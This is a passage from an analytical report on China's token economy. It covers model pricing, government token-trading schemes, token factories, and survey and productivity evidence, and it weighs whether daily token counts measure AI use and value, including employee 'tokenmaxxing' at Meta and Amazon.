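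These companies lose money despite positive gross margins, which leave out the cost of developing new models. In 2025 Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan and lost 3.2 billion yuan according to Zhidongxi, or 4.7 billion according to Gordon. MiniMax lost about 3 yuan for every yuan of revenue.

The best evidence against the argument comes from the wider market for open models, many of them Chinese. Li Mingming cites a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures on corporate AI spending, in which open models' share of tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Those shares imply that an open-model token went from costing about half as much as a closed-model token to less than a fifth as much, and that the gain in volume was too small to offset the lower relative price. Open models' total revenue may still have grown, because the whole market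 was growing, and the spending figures may not include companies that run open models themselves.

The average price paid per token can also fall while list prices rise. IDC expects the average to drop by about 70 percent in 2026, although the academy found that list prices had doubled. Both can be right if customers move from chat to agents. At V4-Pro's prices, tokens cost 0.89 yuan per million in a ten-question conversation before the August increase and 0.84 yuan per million in a 50-step agent task after it.

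### Tokens in government plans and statistics

In spring 2026 the NDA published a draft plan for industry datasets that proposed exploring "token trading" and other new forms of trade, according to *破解数据交易计费难题，促进数据要素市场流动* (2026), by the newspaper Workers' Daily. The agency repeated the idea in June and July, according to headlines in National Business Daily. At the Guiyang expo in August, an NDA official spoke more generally of finding token business models that suit industry, National Business Daily reported. It is unclear what the NDA would like companies to trade besides access to models.

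A scheme in the eastern city of Qingdao uses tokens to divide money among organisations that contribute data. Counting records works badly when some are single numbers and others are long documents, so a city-owned data company converts everything into tokens. It averages the result with the older count of data fields and gives rare data more weight. Data on high blood pressure might have a weight of 1.2, and data on a rare muscle-wasting disease a weight of 3. On the weighted token count alone, a hospital with 10 million tokens of the first kind would receive twice as much as one with 2 million of the second.

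The Qingdao scheme counts the tokens in a dataset, whereas the daily volume is the number that models process. A dataset's count stays the same even if nobody uses it, but a popular model may process the same document thousands of times, adding to the daily volume each time. If officials call both activities token trading, people could easily confuse the figures.

Xing reports that Inner Mongolia has opened a token trading platform and that Guangdong set up a token trading and service centre in July to bring suppliers together, unify standards and provide independent audits. Guizhou pays companies up to 500,000 yuan towards the cost of model services. At 1 yuan per million tokens, the full amount would buy 500 billion tokens, so such subsidies could raise the national count without any change in what customers would buy with their own money.

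Official statistics also count token services as part of China's data industry, which was worth 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026). They are included in "data resource products", which together with data-related software had an output of 4.99 trillion yuan. The report gives no separate value for tokens. IDC's 3.07 billion yuan would be less than 0.1 percent of that output, so token services could grow tenfold and barely change the total.

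### Token factories and the warning about duplication

A "token factory" is a business or facility that combines chips, models, data and scheduling software and sells the output by the token. In Southern Metropolis Daily's *当词元成为价值标尺* (2026), Zhou Heng, a manager at a computing company, compared it to a central kitchen. Companies that wanted to use AI once had to buy the ingredients and cook for themselves, but now they can order a finished meal. Liu Liehong said at the August expo that some factories are built around large groups of chips and try to reduce hardware costs, while others rely on their models and more efficient inference.

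Much of this resembles what cloud companies already do. The main new element is the attempt to use many smaller or mismatched groups of chips together. Dai Guohao, a co-founder of the computing company Infinigence, told Xing that factories can lower the cost of inference by combining different types of chips across several sites.

Local governments have reasons to build such factories even where demand is weak. A factory gives them a new industry to promote and a use for data centres they have already paid for. Inner Mongolia has one of the country's largest, and Chengdu presented its first in September.

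Liu warned about the risk on 20 November at a computing conference in Changsha. He praised token factories as a new form of industrial organisation, but said the NDA would guide the industry and "resolutely avoid low-quality duplicate construction", National Business Daily reported. He named no projects. He also promised better standards for measuring tokens, billing for them and testing their quality, eight months after calling the token a settlement unit.

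### Why a token is hard to trade

Zhao Gang, head of the Saizhi research institute, told Southern Metropolis Daily that tokens could be measured, traded and managed like electricity. But tokens are less uniform than kilowatt-hours, which do the same work whichever power station produced them, because models divide the same text differently and some models do better work. In August, Liu acknowledged that equal numbers of tokens can differ greatly in value depending on the model, the data and the difficulty of the task. He called for research into how to value "effective tokens", but officials have not yet defined the term.

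Customers also find it hard to check what they are buying. Chu Siyuan, an account manager at a data company, said that one agent may use several models with different prices, so its user can hardly tell how many tokens a job took or how the provider calculated the bill. A common billing standard could fix much of this by requiring providers to list input, cached input and output separately for each model, but it would not make the tokens equivalent.

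Even tokens from the same model can differ. The academy tested four open models on several companies' platforms and found that the fastest platform could produce tokens almost twice as quickly as the slowest. A workable contract would therefore have to name the model and its version, separate the types of token, and set a minimum speed and the hours of use.

Such a contract might not last long. The price of V4-Pro tokens rose on 17 August, and by mid-September DeepSeek was sending every request to a different model. A buyer who ordered a year's supply when the price rose would have had the use of V4-Pro for about a month.

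## Whether more tokens mean more use or more value

Chinese officials, including Liu Liehong, treat daily token volume as a sign of how much people use AI and how much value it creates. Surveys only partly support the link to use, because the number of users and the time they spend on AI have risen far less than the token count. The evidence that more tokens mean more value is weaker, and some American companies that encouraged staff to use more tokens ended up paying for useless work.

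In August 2026 Xinhua reported that the surge in tokens reflected active use of AI, and that the value of tokens was visible in workplaces. But six months earlier, *Token消耗是衡量AI市场领导力的误导性指标* (Sun, 2026), from the research firm Gartner, had called token consumption a misleading indicator of market leadership that does not properly reflect business value, efficiency or sustainability.

### Surveys of users

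The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which has surveyed internet use since 1997, publishes the main estimates of how many people use generative AI. Its interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers across the mainland and speak to residents aged six and over. CNNIC weights the answers to match the population. Its *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) gives a margin of error of 0.64 percentage points for results such as the share of people online, but no total sample size. A simple random sample would need about 23,000 people to achieve that margin.

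CNNIC counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the previous six months, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses one all day. The table lists CNNIC's results beside the reported token volumes. The June 2025 user figure comes from China Daily (2025). The mid-2026 figure, which Wang Sibei (2026) describes as an estimate in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, comes from a separate CNNIC report.

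| Date | Users | Share of population | Tokens a day | Tokens a day per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | Over 1 trillion | 4,000 |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | Over 30 trillion | 58,000 |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 100 trillion | 166,000 |
| June 2026 | Over 700 million | Over 50% | Over 175 trillion or over 500 trillion | 250,000 or 714,000 |

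During 2025 the number of users grew 2.4-fold and official token volume grew about 100-fold, so tokens per user grew about 41-fold. Even if the starting volume had been 4 trillion tokens, roughly Doubao's total at the time, tokens per user would have grown tenfold.

Token volume and user numbers both grew fastest in the first half of 2025, when the number of users doubled, and more slowly in the second half. Token volume was therefore a fair guide to when adoption was speeding up, but a very poor guide to how many people were using AI.

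Time spent in AI apps has also grown much more slowly than token use. CNNIC cites figures from the data company QuestMobile showing that people spent 510 million more hours in AI apps in December 2025 than a year earlier. That is an increase of 177 percent and implies a total of about 800 million hours. Users of AI companies' own apps averaged 143 minutes a month, or less than five minutes a day. By the earlier example, 166,000 tokens would be about six conversations of ten questions each, more than most people could fit into five minutes. As with Doubao, much of the volume must come from other kinds of use.

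The number of times people use AI has also grown more slowly than the number of tokens. Wang reports that use of general AI assistants and AI office apps more than doubled in the year to mid-2026. Over the same period, daily token volume grew almost sixfold, even by CCID's lower figure.

CNNIC's survey also found that in December 2025, 76 percent of users asked AI questions, 48 percent used it to make or edit images and video, and 11 percent used it to work on code. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) gives the same first two shares for September 2026, though CNNIC may have reused the December answers. The 11 percent who work on code can still use a large share of the tokens, because coding agents need so many.

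Some important changes in adoption barely affect the token count. The number of internet users aged 60 and over who had used AI rose by 9.4 million in the second half of 2025, to 30.9 million. If each new user had one ten-question conversation a day, together they would add about 0.3 percent to the official token count at the end of the year.

### Surveys of businesses

Business surveys give conflicting results. Wang Weiming of the industry ministry said in summer 2026 that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, Xinhua reports. But CNNIC cites an IDC survey in which the share of industrial companies using large models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. IDC's figure should be the lower one, because it is earlier and covers only large models and agents rather than all AI. IDC may have surveyed larger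 or more technically advanced companies than the ministry did.

Even IDC's fivefold increase is much smaller than the 17-fold growth it found in businesses' token use on public clouds between those years. Part of the difference is that an adoption rate counts a company once, whether it uses AI in one office or throughout its factories. CNNIC found that 13.9 percent of employed internet users had work related to AI in December 2025, up 3.1 percentage points in six months. CNNIC's question is vague, but the low figure suggests that many companies that have adopted AI use it in only a few jobs.

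### Evidence on productivity

Wang Weiming also said that AI visual inspection systems were more than six times as efficient as people at finding tiny defects, and that AI models had shortened preclinical research on some new drugs by 40 percent. Xinhua presents these gains as evidence of the value of tokens, but it gives no comparison group for either figure and doesn't explain how it was measured. A visual inspection system may not use a language model, so a factory could become much more productive while adding almost nothing to the national token count.

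No controlled study relating token spending to results in Chinese companies appears to be public, and the most useful data comes from abroad. Jellyfish's *Is "tokenmaxxing" cost effective?* (2026) examined 12,000 software developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. "Tokenmaxxing" is the practice of using as many tokens as possible, on the theory that more use means more output. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, measured output in merged pull requests (code changes that a team has accepted).

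| Developers, by token spending | Spending in the quarter | Merged pull requests | Reported cost per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | About $3 | 11 | $0.28 |
| Highest fifth | $1,822 | 23 | $89.32 |

The heaviest spenders produced about twice as much for roughly 600 times the money. Jellyfish concludes that moderate use across a whole company is better value than extreme use by a few people. But the 12 additional pull requests cost about $150 each, which may be much less than what a programmer's time to write them would cost, so the extra spending could still be worthwhile despite sharply diminishing returns.

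In a subset of about 7,500 developers, the median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, and those in the top tenth used about 69 million. Jellyfish summarizes this as nearly ten times the tokens for about twice the output. That understates the difference in total tokens, because the tenfold gap is per pull request and the heaviest users also completed more pull requests.

The study is good evidence that token use and output rise together, and that tokens rise much faster, but it doesn't show that tokens caused the higher output. Productive developers may use AI more, or managers may give them larger projects. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, and a developer can split one change into several.

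### When tokens become a target

Some companies have made token use a goal for their staff. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked more than 85,000 colleagues and awarded titles such as "Token Legend", according to The Decoder. These employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is 2 trillion a day, or 1.4 percent of China's official daily total in March 2026. The average employee used nearly twice as many tokens as a developer at the 90th percentile in Jellyfish's data. Some staff left agents running for hours to raise their scores.

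The leaderboard closed two days after news of it became public. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had taken it down voluntarily. The company also had an official dashboard for software engineers, and its head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

Amazon employees also ran trivial tasks through an internal AI tool to climb a leaderboard, Fortune (2026) reported in May, citing the Financial Times. Amazon later closed the leaderboard, and a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" (Fortune, 2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes an engineer who was new to a company and worried about seeming insufficiently "AI-native". To raise their token count, the engineer asked AI to look things up in documentation, although this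 was ten times slower, and had it build throwaway prototypes. The newsletter also reports that Salesforce set "minimum" and "ideal" targets for spending on tokens.

By July 2026 American companies were cutting back on AI because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months.

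The evidence from China is much thinner. Machine Heart's *Why Meta Employees Are Burning 60 Trillion AI Tokens* says that Alibaba and Tencent also turned token consumption into a competitive performance target. Neither company appears to have confirmed this. If it is true, the effect on the national total depends on whether the NDA counts their internal use. Incentives on the selling side, including Volcano Engine's token targets for sales staff and local subsidies for model use, are better documented. These can raise volume without anyone deliberately wasting tokens, because a salesperson may sign up customers who get little from the service.

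### Why the count can mislead in both directions

Token counts rise when agents repeat work or fail at it, but better AI can lower them. If a new model needs half as many tokens per task and people give it 50 percent more tasks, completed work rises by half while token use falls by a quarter. Digital Today's *Heavy AI token use does not translate into proportionate output* reports that Nicholas Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of research, thinks the token count may not reflect a developer's productivity because it depends so much on the model and its settings.

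Companies' attempts to save money can make the token count even harder to interpret. The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports that large companies are limiting employees' AI use, switching to smaller models, and reserving the most expensive ones for hard requests. Limiting use lowers the count, but switching to a smaller model may raise it if the model needs more attempts. Either change could leave the amount of useful work the same.

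The value of a token also depends on what it is for. Ouyang and Huang estimate the value created by a million tokens in different uses:

| Use | Value per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Help with medical diagnosis or analysing legal contracts | Hundreds to thousands of dollars |
| Writing code or polishing academic papers | Tens to hundreds of dollars |
| Customer service or help with emails | A few dollars to tens of dollars |
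| Chat with game characters or stories for entertainment | Less than $1 |
| Meaningless repeated conversation or junk content | Close to zero, or negative |

These estimates come without data or calculations, so the amounts are guesses, but a wide range is plausible. If the range is roughly right, a small share of the tokens could create most of the value. Suppose that 1 percent of the 140 trillion tokens a day went to medical and legal work worth $1,000 per million tokens, and the rest to game chat worth $1 per million. The 1 percent would create $1.4 billion of value a day and the other 99 percent about $140 million. Raising the share of medical and legal work to 2 percent would nearly double the total value without changing the token count.

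Ouyang and Huang also say that much of the 140 trillion comes from basic, low-value exchanges, but they offer no breakdown to support this. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that agents, video and internal work make up much of the volume, though some of that work may have little value too.

### The case for counting tokens

Paid token volume is better evidence of value than a survey in which people say they find AI useful, because a customer who pays for tokens presumably expects them to be worth at least their price. Zhipu's customers used far more tokens even after the company raised its prices. But most of Doubao's tokens have no outside buyer, so this argument applies to only part of the Chinese total. It is also weaker when an employer pays and the employee chooses how much to use. Amazon's staff had a reason to run trivial tasks because they were not paying for the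 tokens.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends heavy spending on tokens. The Decoder reports that he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used too few. Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, so Huang benefits when companies follow this advice. A developer at the 90th percentile in Jellyfish's data used about $690 worth of tokens a month, which adds up to less than 2 percent of a $500,000 salary over a year.

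A stronger argument for token counts is that they are available quickly. Liu announced the March figure before the month was over, while CNNIC published its December survey in February. Productivity studies can take much longer, and a government that waited for them might miss a rapid change in demand for chips and electricity. Whether the tokens were useful matters less for tracking that demand, since wasted tokens also need computing capacity.

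Tracking tokens can also help early in adoption. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, from DORA, a research programme on software teams, accepts that leaderboards can encourage hesitant developers to experiment. It says adoption does not guarantee results, but teams cannot get results without some adoption. DORA still recommends that companies stop trying to maximise tokens and focus on the abilities of the whole team.

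Amazon took a similar position in October 2026, when it revised its guidance for software engineers. The guidance treats token use as a potentially useful signal but warns that making it a target may add cost or complexity (EconoTimes, *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes*, 2026). *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) also reports that the company kept such measures. Amazon still wants its engineers to embrace AI, but also to recognise when it does not help (Osmonbekov, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, 2026).

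### Other ways to measure AI

Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, has proposed counting "daily active agents", the number of agents that help people complete tasks each day. Global Times reports that IDC estimated 28.6 million active agents worldwide in 2025 and expected 79.4 million in 2026. Zheng Weimin prefers this measure to counting tokens, which he compares to paying employees by how many tokens they use. But an agent can be active all day without finishing anything. Meta's staff left agents running to raise their token scores, and doing the same would also raise a count of active agents.

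Counting completed tasks would avoid that problem if someone could check the results. Checking is easier in programming, where a team accepts or rejects a change, than in giving advice or writing a report. A hotel booking and a month of drug research would also each count as one task, unless someone decided how much each was worth.

Revenue shows what customers pay for AI services and is harder to inflate than a token count. But it misses free apps, companies' internal use and open models that organisations run themselves, and it can fall when competition makes a useful service cheaper. China's existing statistics are also too broad to isolate AI revenue. *2026年1—5月份互联网和相关服务业运行情况*, from the industry ministry's Operation Monitoring and Coordination Bureau (2026), put larger internet companies' revenue at 874.9 billion yuan for January to May, up 10.4 percent from a year earlier. At that rate,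 even the simple estimate of 51 billion yuan a year for 140 trillion tokens a day would be about 2.4 percent of these companies' annual revenue.

Time saved is closer to what most employers want to know. CNNIC reports that AI "digital employees" in Shenzhen cut the time needed to review official documents by 90 percent. If review had taken a tenth of the time spent on each document, the overall saving would be 9 percent, or less if staff had to correct mistakes. Measuring time saved also leaves out work that nobody would have done without AI, such as checking every contract instead of a sample.

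Ouyang and Huang want the NDA and the industry ministry to publish an index of "token efficiency", based on measures such as output per token and how fully models complete tasks. Companies with high scores would get preference in government purchasing and access to computing capacity. The index would discourage the waste that a simple token count rewards, but it could push companies towards easy tasks. An agent that spends 10 million tokens on a difficult software fault would score lower than a chatbot that answers thousands of simple questions, even if fixing the fault was worth more.
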